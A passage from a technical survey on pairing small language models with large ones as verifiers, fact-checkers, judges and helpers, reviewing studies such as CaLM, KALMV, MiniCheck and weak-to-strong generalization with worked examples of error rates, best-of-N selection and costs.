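Most small verifiers output a probability that the answer is correct, and a program accepts the answer if the probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. Others write out their reasoning and end with a verdict. In both cases, two rates describe the verifier's performance: the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy. A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, even if 95% of the answers are right.

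### Three sources of strength

A small verifier can learn which mistakes the large model tends to make if it is trained on thousands of the model's replies that people have marked as correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues' original argument is similar, but their labels describe customers' messages instead of answers.

Access to evidence is another advantage, because a verifier with the returns policy in its input can catch the false deadline without other information about the shop. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) tested this with two general-purpose models of about 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters, neither trained for the task. They checked answers about a retailer's staff handbook one sentence at a time, with the relevant passage in the prompt. Their combined F1 for telling correct answers from partly correct ones was 0.81, about 11% higher than ChatGPT's.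 But the test used only about 100 sets of questions, and Cheung chose the thresholds that gave the best scores. Calling every answer correct would have given an F1 of 0.67.

A small model may also rely more on the document it receives, because it retains fewer facts from pretraining. A large model pretrained on thousands of returns policies might write "60 days" because many shops allow that.

### CaLM: answering again from the cited documents

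Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CaLM*, built a system around the last of these ideas. It handles questions whose answers must cite sources, and it works in five steps:

1. A search program ranks passages by their relevance to the question.
2. The large model reads the top five and writes an answer with citations.
3. The small model answers the same question, but sees only the passages that the large model cited.
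4. A program compares the two answers and accepts the large model's answer if they are similar enough.
5. Otherwise, the program keeps the statements that both answers support, adds new passages, and has the large model correct and complete its draft. The process then repeats, with at most four drafts in total.

If the large model cites the wrong passage, or writes something from memory and attaches an irrelevant citation, the small model will probably fail to reach the same answer.

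The comparison in step 4 uses ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share. This is a crude test for short answers. For example, "You have 60 days to return the pump" and "You have 30 days to return the pump" share five of their seven word pairs, which gives a score of 0.71. The acceptance threshold on one of the datasets was 0.5, so an answer with the wrong deadline would pass.

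Hsu and colleagues tested CaLM on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, such as who sang a song that several artists recorded. QAMPARI asks for lists, and ELI5 asks for explanations. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's text-unicorn as the large models, and compared CaLM with each model writing one answer from five passages. The table shows the change in points, using the better of two search programs for ASQA and QAMPARI. Where correctness or citation has two measures, the column shows their average.

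| Dataset | Large model | Fluency | Correctness | Citations | Reported average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-3.5 | +12.1 | +3.1 | −0.2 | +2.78 |
| ASQA | text-unicorn | +18.8 | +4.4 | +2.8 | +7.19 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-3.5 | not measured | +4.4 | +3.5 | +3.93 |
| QAMPARI | text-unicorn | not measured | +2.7 | +3.1 | +2.88 |
| ELI5 | GPT-3.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +1.25 |
| ELI5 | text-unicorn | +1.2 | −0.3 | +11.2 | +5.86 |

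(The separate ASQA scores for GPT-3.5 imply an average gain of 3.70, not 2.78.)

Hsu and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 1.5 to 7 points, but these averages combine quite different improvements. Fluency, which measures how closely the text resembles the reference answers, accounts for 4.7 of the 7.19 points in the best result. On ELI5, the citations improved but the answers were no more correct. Correctness rose by about 3 to 4 points on the other two datasets, which is the best evidence that CaLM makes answers more reliable.

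The small model's size seems to matter less than which passages it receives. The verifier had 13 billion parameters, well above the usual range for a small supervised model. On QAMPARI with text-unicorn, it improved results by 2.88 points, compared with 2.04 for a 7-billion-parameter version and 1.76 for a 70-billion one. When text-unicorn checked its own output, the gain was 2.57. When the 13-billion verifier received all the passages instead of only the cited ones, its gain fell to 0.97. Restricting the evidence therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement, and using a different model for the check added only 0.3 points.

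CaLM uses two models without fine-tuning either for the task, so it doesn't test whether a small model has learned something useful from labels. The models differ mainly in the input they receive and how much information they store.

### Training a verifier to recognise two kinds of failure

A system that searches for documents before answering can fail because the search found the wrong passage, or because the large model didn't base its answer on the right one. The first problem calls for a new search and the second for a new answer, so it helps to know which happened. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-parameter model called KALMV to tell these failures apart. It takes the question, the passage and the answer as input, and classifies the result as a passage that doesn't help, an answer that isn't based on the passage,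 or neither.

A program created the training labels from ordinary question-answering data. If the passage did not contain the known correct answer, the program labelled the case a search failure. If the passage did contain it but the model's answer shared no words with the passage, the program labelled the case a failure to use the passage. KALMV averages its probabilities over five wordings of the instruction. When KALMV finds a problem, the system searches again or answers again, up to a fixed limit, and withholds the answer if the problem remains.

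Training on labels made a clear difference. KALMV, a small verifier, gave the right verdict 78.4% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. ChatGPT, a large prompted model, was right 65.7% of the time, but this was a 2023 version, which is now a weak baseline.

With the verifier, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.3% to 50.4% when the model writing the answers also had 250 million parameters, but the second figure appears to cover only the questions that the system answered. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 questions right, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones. The system then gives 120 right answers and 119 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to about 50% with no new correct answers. Users may want doubtful answers withheld, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing the share of questions that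 went unanswered.

### Small fact-checkers

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a more general checker, which takes any document and any sentence and estimates whether the document supports the sentence. The best version has 770 million parameters. Schwartz's detector for image descriptions is similar, but uses a picture as the evidence.

The small model's training data are designed to stop it from simply matching a claim to a similar-looking line in the document. GPT-3.5 breaks a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, and then a document that contains all of these sentences. For the claim "Customers have 60 days to return a pump", the two sentences might be "The standard return period is 30 days" and "Aquarium equipment has twice the standard return period". GPT-4 then writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences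 and so no longer supports the claim. A second procedure starts from documents written by people, removes sentences one at a time, and has GPT-4 check which claims the rest still supports. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and another 21,000 came from ANLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to trick language models.

The test was LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets where people judged whether documents support statements. The last row of the table shows a model of the same type and size as MiniCheck, but trained only on ANLI.

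| Checker | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore, an earlier small checker | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| Same model as MiniCheck, 163,000 ANLI examples | 61.4 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the price. The labels mattered a lot, as the last row shows. The same model scored 13.3 points lower when it was trained on nearly five times as many examples, but of the wrong kind. MiniCheck's labels came largely from GPT-4, so the small model learned to do cheaply what a large one could already do. Its accuracy ranged from 86.2% on one dataset to 59.0% on ExpertQA, where GPT-4 scored only 59.2%.

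Newer large models are probably now better at checking facts than small checkers. The benchmark's own post, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 above the GPT-4 versions of the time. More recent scores come second-hand from *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* (2026), a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. On a related test based on interviews, it lists an F1 of 85.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.2 for GPT-5 and 74.3 for MiniCheck. All of those models are now old too. The case for a small checker therefore depends increasingly on its lower cost, which matters because a thorough check examines every sentence of every reply.

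Companies also use such detectors to compare large models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara has used its own detector since 2023 to rank models by their hallucination rates. Any systematic error in the detector then becomes an error in the ranking.

### How often is a flagged answer really wrong?

Suppose 5% of the shop's replies contain an error, and a verifier flags 80% of the wrong replies and 10% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, well above MiniCheck's. Of 1,000 replies, 50 are wrong and the verifier flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct replies. So only 40 of the 135 flagged replies, or about 30%, are wrong.

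In general, if $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flagged answers that are wrong} = \frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on how often the large model is wrong:

| Replies with an error | Flagged, of 1,000 | Share of flagged replies that are wrong | Errors missed |
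|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 2 |

The verifier is still useful at a 5% error rate. Staff can read the 135 flagged replies instead of all 1,000, and only 1.2% of the unflagged replies contain an error. But if the shop automatically deleted every flagged reply, it would delete more than two correct ones for each wrong one. As the large model improves, errors become rarer but the number of false alarms hardly falls, so checking the flagged replies may eventually take more staff time than it is worth.

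Checking sentence by sentence makes this worse. If the false-alarm rate is 10% per sentence and the alarms are independent, a fully correct six-sentence reply has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. The shop would need a much higher alarm threshold, and would then miss more real errors.

### Choosing among many solutions

A verifier can also improve the answers if the large model writes several and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced an influential version of this method, using GPT-3 models and school arithmetic problems.

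They first fine-tuned a generator model to solve problems and had it write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. A program labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a separate verifier on these labels to estimate, after every token, the probability that the solution would be correct. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier picked one.

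With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. But writing and checking 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model. The verifier also gave no benefit when there were few training problems.

When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This supports using a small model as the checker. But they suggest the reason may be that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly.

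### When more choice makes the result worse

Cobbe and colleagues' results improved as the generator wrote more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse. This is probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that for a hard problem, 5% of the generator's solutions are right, 94.9% are wrong in ways the verifier recognises, and 0.1% are wrong but get an even higher score than the right ones. The system succeeds if the pool contains at least one right solution and no deceptive one. With $N$ solutions, the chance of that is

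$$0.999^N - 0.949^N$$

| Solutions in the pool | Chance that the top-scoring one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,200 | 4% |

Extra solutions help at first because they make the pool more likely to contain a right one. After about 100, the pool almost certainly contains one, and each further solution mainly adds a chance of a wrong one that looks right. The decline in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment was milder because problems vary in difficulty and real scores overlap more.

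A partial remedy is to let the top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. Letting the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. Voting probably helps because right solutions outnumber deceptive ones. In the example, a pool of 3,200 contains about 3 deceptive solutions and 160 right ones, so the top 30 would include roughly 27 right ones, which would easily win the vote.

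The shop would face the same problem if it had the large model rewrite a reply until the verifier accepted it. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong replies and the large model gets a particular question wrong every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong reply gets through rises from 20% after one attempt to 59% after four. Baek and colleagues saw a mild form of this in KALMV's system. With more attempts, it delivered more of the correct answers, but a slightly smaller share of the answers it delivered were correct.

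### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues studied how the difficulty of a problem, the strength of the generator and the strength of the verifier interact. They had each of 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, check solutions from all the others. The tests included 2,347 mathematics problems, along with questions about general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers worked from a prompt, with no special training.

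Verifiers accepted right answers more reliably on easy problems, but a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they rejected wrong ones. That depended mainly on which model had written the answer. On mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so its solution looks sound.

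To see how this affects the benefit of checking, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers from both models, and that the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Keeping only accepted answers raises the weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 74%, but the stronger model's only from 80% to 81%.

A better verifier doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifiers. The gap between them narrowed when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong, but in those cases neither verifier helped much. On problems of medium difficulty, where checking helped most, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems. So a small general-purpose verifier could replace a large one mainly where checking helped little.

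Labels or outside evidence might change that, since these verifiers had neither. For example, a verifier can run a computer program and reject it if the output is wrong, however convincing the code looks. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model trained to generate test inputs that separate good programs from bad ones. On easy problems it did about as well as random test inputs, because both were close to the maximum score, but its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

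### Do trained judges work on new tasks?

A verifier trained on labels may have learned shortcuts that work only on similar data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge answer quality. Three of them were trained to pick the better of two answers. The last column of the table gives the range of scores across four sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer is more polished or longer. Guessing would score 50%.

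| Judge | JudgeLM's test (%) | PandaLM's test (%) | Misleading pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 21–47 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 64–77 |

Three of the judges did fairly well on each other's ordinary tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. On the misleading pairs, however, all three did worse than guessing, which suggests they had learned to reward polish. The fourth judge, Prometheus, had learned to grade single answers, and it got only 24.6% right on JudgeLM's test when asked to choose between two. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54.2%.

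Changing the instructions hardly affected the trained judges. When the task was to spot invented facts in answers to questions, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with a prompt about factual accuracy and 59.6% with its usual prompt, while GPT-4 scored 72.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. In support of this, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which can't write explanations at all, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. They suggest a cascade that sends the judge's least confident cases to GPT-4, which matched GPT-4's accuracy for half the cost. (Model judges can also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, which is a separate problem.)

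Verifiers that compare an answer with a document seem to transfer better, perhaps because the task stays the same when the subject changes. Baek and colleagues trained KALMV on one dataset and used it on another, in four combinations. The final F1 was 3.3 points higher than with same-dataset training in one combination, and 4.5, 9.0 and 11.2 points lower in the other three. MiniCheck was also scored on ten datasets without being adjusted for any of them.

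The large model that the verifier checks will change too. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on pairs of right and wrong answers from older, weaker models. On mathematics, every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Any judge would probably lose some accuracy, since strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. But retraining on the newer models' answers recovered up to 7.6 points, so part of the problem was outdated training data. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not been trained on.

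Judges trained on the newer answers did almost as well on the older answers as judges trained on the older ones. For two of the three models, continuing to train an existing judge on new answers worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. When the shop replaces its large model, it should therefore have staff label a sample of the new model's replies. It should use some of them to continue training the verifier and the rest to measure how many errors the verifier still catches.

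## Does a small model still help when the large one is much stronger?

In SuperICL and SuperContext, the small model was usually more accurate than the large one it assisted. Large models have improved a lot since 2023, so the small model is now weaker on many tasks. Wang and colleagues paired the same small models with three large ones of increasing strength, which shows how the benefit changes. On seven multiple-choice datasets, LLaMA 3 70B averaged 60.4%, DeepSeek r1-14B 68.8% and QwQ-32B 80.8%. The fine-tuned small models, mostly RoBERTa and its medical and legal counterparts, averaged 44.6%.

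### Two models that train each other

In their method, help goes in both directions:

1. The small model answers a question, and its answer goes into the large model's prompt if its confidence is high enough, as described earlier. For questions that need a written answer, confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.6.
2. The small model trains again on part of the labelled data, learning from both the correct answers and the large model's answers.
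3. The small model answers the rest of the labelled questions, and the large model scores each answer from 0 to 1.
4. For every answer that scores below 0.8, the large model writes three similar questions and answers them, and the small model trains on those too.
5. The whole cycle runs a second time.

Nobody checks the answers to the invented questions, so the small model may learn some of the large model's mistakes. The large model's parameters never change, and it benefits only from the small model's predictions in its prompt. The table shows the large model's score without and with those predictions.

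| Dataset | Small model alone | LLaMA 3 70B | DeepSeek r1-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 33.07 | 52.40 → 54.71 | 68.34 → 69.40 | 81.74 → 82.13 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 42.65 | 53.73 → 56.92 | 62.18 → 63.25 | 71.20 → 72.27 |
| JEC-QA (Chinese law) | 24.22 | 38.98 → 40.28 | 40.85 → 42.09 | 58.10 → 59.57 |
| SciQ (science) | 63.0 | 83.5 → 83.8 | 94.5 → 94.7 | 94.4 → 94.4 |
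| CSQA (common sense) | 60.69 | 73.38 → 74.61 | 81.90 → 82.80 | 86.57 → 87.39 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 33.49 | 57.91 → 61.14 | 62.37 → 64.52 | 78.80 → 79.57 |
| ReClor (logic) | 55.4 | 62.6 → 66.0 | 71.4 → 73.4 | 94.6 → 94.8 |
| ProtoQA (common sense, written answers) | 49.1 | 38.2 → 40.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 40.2 → 41.6 |

On the seven multiple-choice datasets, the average gain falls from 2.1 points for LLaMA to 1.2 for DeepSeek and 0.7 for QwQ. Some of the QwQ gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On ReClor, the change is one question out of 500. Because the large models choose their words partly at random, running QwQ again without the small model's help could easily change one answer.

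The exception is JEC-QA, where the gain is about the same for all three models. QwQ got 42% of the 4,215 questions wrong without help, so there was plenty to correct, and it got 62 more right with help. A large model can be very strong in general and still have room to improve on a particular task.

Using the large model to teach the small ones helped more when the large model was stronger. The small models gained an average of 2.3 points from LLaMA, 3.3 from DeepSeek and 3.5 from QwQ, but still scored only about 48%.

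The results also suggest that some large models are less prone to copying bad suggestions. SuperICL lowered LLaMA's score on SciQ as well as on CSQA, but it did not lower DeepSeek's or QwQ's score on any of the eight datasets, even though the small model was right on only a third of the MedQA questions. Both models reason at length before answering, which may help them reject a wrong suggestion.

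### Why the gain shrinks

With LLaMA on ReClor, the method scored 66.0%, while always making the best choice between LLaMA's and RoBERTa's answers would have given 88.0%. QwQ alone scored 94.6%, so replacing LLaMA with QwQ helped more than any rule for choosing between those answers could.

RoBERTa can correct far fewer errors for QwQ than for LLaMA, and those corrections are harder to identify. Among the questions that exactly one of RoBERTa and LLaMA gets right, RoBERTa is right on 44%, so its answer is worth taking seriously when the two disagree. QwQ gets only 27 of the 500 questions wrong. If RoBERTa is as accurate on those 27 as on the rest, it can correct about 15 of them, but it is wrong on about 211 questions that QwQ gets right. RoBERTa would then be right on only 7% of the questions that exactly one of the two gets right. Identifying those cases would take very good evidence, and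 RoBERTa's confidence is unlikely to be enough.

On ProtoQA, by contrast, the large models did worse with the small model's help than the small model did alone. ProtoQA questions have many acceptable answers, and the score measures how many of them a model covers in at most ten attempts. The small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 45,000 of these questions, scored 49.1 alone, while the large models scored 40.2 to 43.8 with its help.

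Wang and colleagues designed the prompt on the assumption that small models always do worse than large ones. On ProtoQA, it would have been better to use only the small model's answers. The large models were still useful as teachers, raising the small model's score to between 50.7 and 51.7. The test has only 52 questions, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the ranking was the same with all three large models.

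### Training a large model on a small one's labels

A small model can also help a stronger one by labelling its training data. Goel and colleagues tested this with weak-to-strong generalization, a setup that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed to simulate how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model stands in for the human expert.

They used the same models and 15 language tasks as in their comparison of fine-tuned pairs, and divided each task's labelled examples, up to 10,000 of them, into two halves. For each task, they trained a small model on the true labels of one half and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels without showing it the true ones. The training formula also rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, so that it would not copy every mistake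 the small model made.

The students reached 82.5%, 3.3 points better than the small models that taught them but below the 86.3% that the larger models reached with true labels. The shop might therefore get the most use from the small model's labels on a much larger set of old messages that nobody has sorted.

The students gained most on tasks where their errors differed from their teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of this could be because a student has more to learn from a teacher that is much more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35, and the variance explained dropped from about 72% to 12%.

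Even the weaker correlation is based on less evidence than you would expect from 180 training runs. The similarity between two models depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on which models were paired, so the runs effectively covered only about 15 different similarity values. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker teachers because those teachers had made students worse on some tasks, so a small model has to be good at the task before its labels are worth using.

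Students trained on the teacher's labels were right on 42.2% of the test cases that the teacher got right but a student trained on true labels got wrong. They had apparently learned something from the teacher that the other student had not learned from true labels alone. Some of those successes were luck, since each task had only two possible answers and retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about 11% of its answers. But 42.2% is well above the roughly 12% that they got right among cases that both the teacher and the other student got wrong. The cases that the teacher got right and the other student got wrong make up only 2.9% of the test data, so the successes on them add about 1.2 points to accuracy.

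### Strong models increasingly make the same mistakes

If different errors are what make a second model useful, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 general-purpose models using a version of error consistency that also takes account of how confident the models are and which wrong answers they choose. The observed agreement becomes:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

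Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o_i$. The inner sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For the impeller message, using the probabilities given earlier, this sum is 0.48 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 0.40. The correction for chance works as before.

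More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions did not explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result using a different method, counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. That baseline is too low, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would choose those too. But more accurate pairs chose the same wrong option more often, even after the researchers allowed for models from the same company. Difficulty alone also can't explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra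 X v3 chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

A checker also tends to give too much credit to a model that makes similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

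Kim and colleagues add that a judge that relies on its own answers overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones, because it can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. A small verifier would therefore underrate a strong large model unless it had a document to check the answer against.

### Are small supervised models different?

Those surveys covered general-purpose models, which learn from much the same text and often from similar instructions. A small model trained on one organisation's labels might be an exception. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested this by comparing RoBERTa with prompted large models, including members of the Gemma 4 and GPT-5.5 families. They measured the overlap in errors as the number of texts both models got wrong, divided by the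 number at least one got wrong.

| Pair | Tweets, civil or uncivil | Texts sorted by whether they express a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Two large models | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa and a large model | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated errors | 0.13 | 0.12 |

RoBERTa's errors overlapped with the large models' about half as much as the large models' errors overlapped with each other. On the tweets, all five large-model setups failed on 298 cases, and RoBERTa got 182 of them right. (Two of the five setups were the same Mistral model with different prompts, but even the least similar pair of large-model setups overlapped by 0.44.)

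Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that the large models classify incivility by similar criteria, while RoBERTa learns the boundary from the training data. This is the original argument about task knowledge, applied to recent models. But it only works if the labels are consistent. In the second dataset, which had an "unclear" label, all five large-model setups missed the same 44 "unclear" texts, and RoBERTa labeled only one of them correctly.

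When two models make different errors, combining them helps only if there is a good rule for when to trust each one. A majority vote of the six models would get all 298 tweets wrong, because five of the six are wrong on each tweet.

A study of product reviews suggests that RoBERTa differs for reasons other than its architecture and size, and that not every small classifier would do. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model trained on sentence pairs like those in MNLI but not on labelled reviews. The models judged 500 French and 500 Japanese reviews as positive or negative.

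In Rajiv and colleagues' test on 1,000 reviews, adding the small model, mDeBERTa, to Gemini could correct at most 12 reviews. Gemini made only 35 errors, and mDeBERTa made the same mistake on 23 of them. mDeBERTa was right on about a third of the reviews Gemini got wrong, compared with 90% of all reviews. Without labels for the task, it mainly did the same classification as Gemini less accurately. Rajiv and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model complement each other, and report that the small model's errors overlapped with each large model's by only about 24%, but their counts show that this is a share of mDeBERTa's 97 errors.

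Training on labelled examples can teach a small model to follow task rules that a stronger model breaks. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) compares a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a prompted GPT-4o at judging whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it, or isn't enough to decide. When no evidence was available for the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", GPT-4o answered that it was false. The claim is false, but the task was to judge only by the evidence. Mistral had learned to do this and correctly answered that there wasn't enough. But Mistral made a mistake on a claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves. In the evidence, female prisoners were ten times as likely as male prisoners to do so. Mistral seems to have matched the words "ten times", while GPT-4o read the evidence correctly.

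*Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) tested a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted large model on detecting threats and solutions in German news about climate change. When the two disagreed, BERT was correct about twice as often as the large model.

The table puts these pairs on the same scale as RoBERTa and QwQ, counting only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong.

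| Small model and large model | Task | Small model trained on the task's labels? | How often the small one was the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a prompted model | Framing in climate news | Yes | About 65% |
| Mistral 7B and GPT-4o | Scientific claims | Yes | 55% |
| RoBERTa and LLaMA 3 70B | ReClor | Yes | 44% |
| mDeBERTa and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Product reviews | No | 14% |
| RoBERTa and QwQ-32B | ReClor | Yes | About 7% (estimate) |

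The small models do best on tasks that depend on definitions somebody had to settle, such as what counts as a threat or as enough evidence. Labels help much less with logic questions once the large model can reason well. The two leading results involve older or unspecified large models, so a current one might be right in more of the disagreements. But even a stronger model can't infer how an organisation decided a borderline case.

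### Giving the large model the same labels

The strongest objection to using a small supervised model is that most of these comparisons are unfair, because the small model gets thousands of labels while the large one gets an instruction and perhaps a few examples. A developer who has the labels could also use them to fine-tune the large model, or put hundreds of labeled examples in a long prompt. If that works better, there may be no reason to combine two models.

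Fine-tuning helps large models. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), it raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 for classifying the political leaning of news articles from 50.07 to 72.48. In *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o to sort reports about software problems raised its precision by about 27% on one project and 9% on another. These papers show that training on labeled data improves a large model, but they don't show whether a small model would still help after that.

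Beno's fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with ELECTRA's predictions in its prompt, and Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored a point higher than a tiny encoder. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that none of its combinations of models significantly beat a single fine-tuned GPT-4o. An ensemble that also included older kinds of model did about as well as GPT-4o but was more complex.

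The labels do not always favour the large model, however. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) compared three inexpensive methods on six difficult tasks: fine-tuning a BERT-like model, training a classifier on a large model's internal activity, and prompting a large model without examples. The BERT-like models were the best choice for most tasks, particularly those where the wording clearly indicates the label. Training the classifier also used the labels but did not change the large model's own parameters, so it is a weaker competitor than full fine-tuning. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend fine-tuning the best open large model as a second benchmark, but report that the gains depend on the task.

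Long prompts have done less well in tests so far. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that adding examples to a prompt improved performance at first, then made it worse, with a sharp drop beyond about 900 examples. When there was little data, three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. The 14-billion-parameter model did better with long prompts than the 7-billion one, so the much larger models of 2026 may have a higher limit, or none that matters in practice.

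Some sets of labeled examples are too large to fit in a prompt. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, trained a small model on 170,623 descriptions of terrorist attacks. At 50 tokens each, they would take up about 8.5 million tokens. A developer could retrieve only the most similar examples for each case, but Bodner's tests showed that this helps some models much more than others.

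When a large model can use all the labels, it usually matches or beats the small one, which adds little to its accuracy. The remaining arguments for a small model are mostly practical.

### What the small model still offers

The clearest advantage of a small model is its lower cost, and most of the saving now comes from using the model rather than training it. Fine-tuning the Mistral model for scientific claims cost $0.35. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that fine-tuning through OpenAI's service costs about $10 for GPT-4.1-nano and $200 for GPT-4.1, which is little compared with the $11,000 that Walmart's labels cost. At that paper's prices, judging a million research ideas would cost $100 with the fine-tuned nano model and $1,000 with GPT-4.1. Valdes Gonzalez's classifiers cost about $10 per million news articles, although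 news articles and research ideas differ in length. Long prompts cost even more. If the shop put 900 old messages of 40 tokens each in every prompt, and input cost $1 per million tokens, sorting a million new messages would cost about $36,000 before any discount for repeated text.

Small models are also fast. In a test by Mathur and colleagues, RoBERTa classified 10,000 survey answers in 12 minutes on one modest graphics processor, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. A business with a few hundred messages a day would hardly notice the difference.

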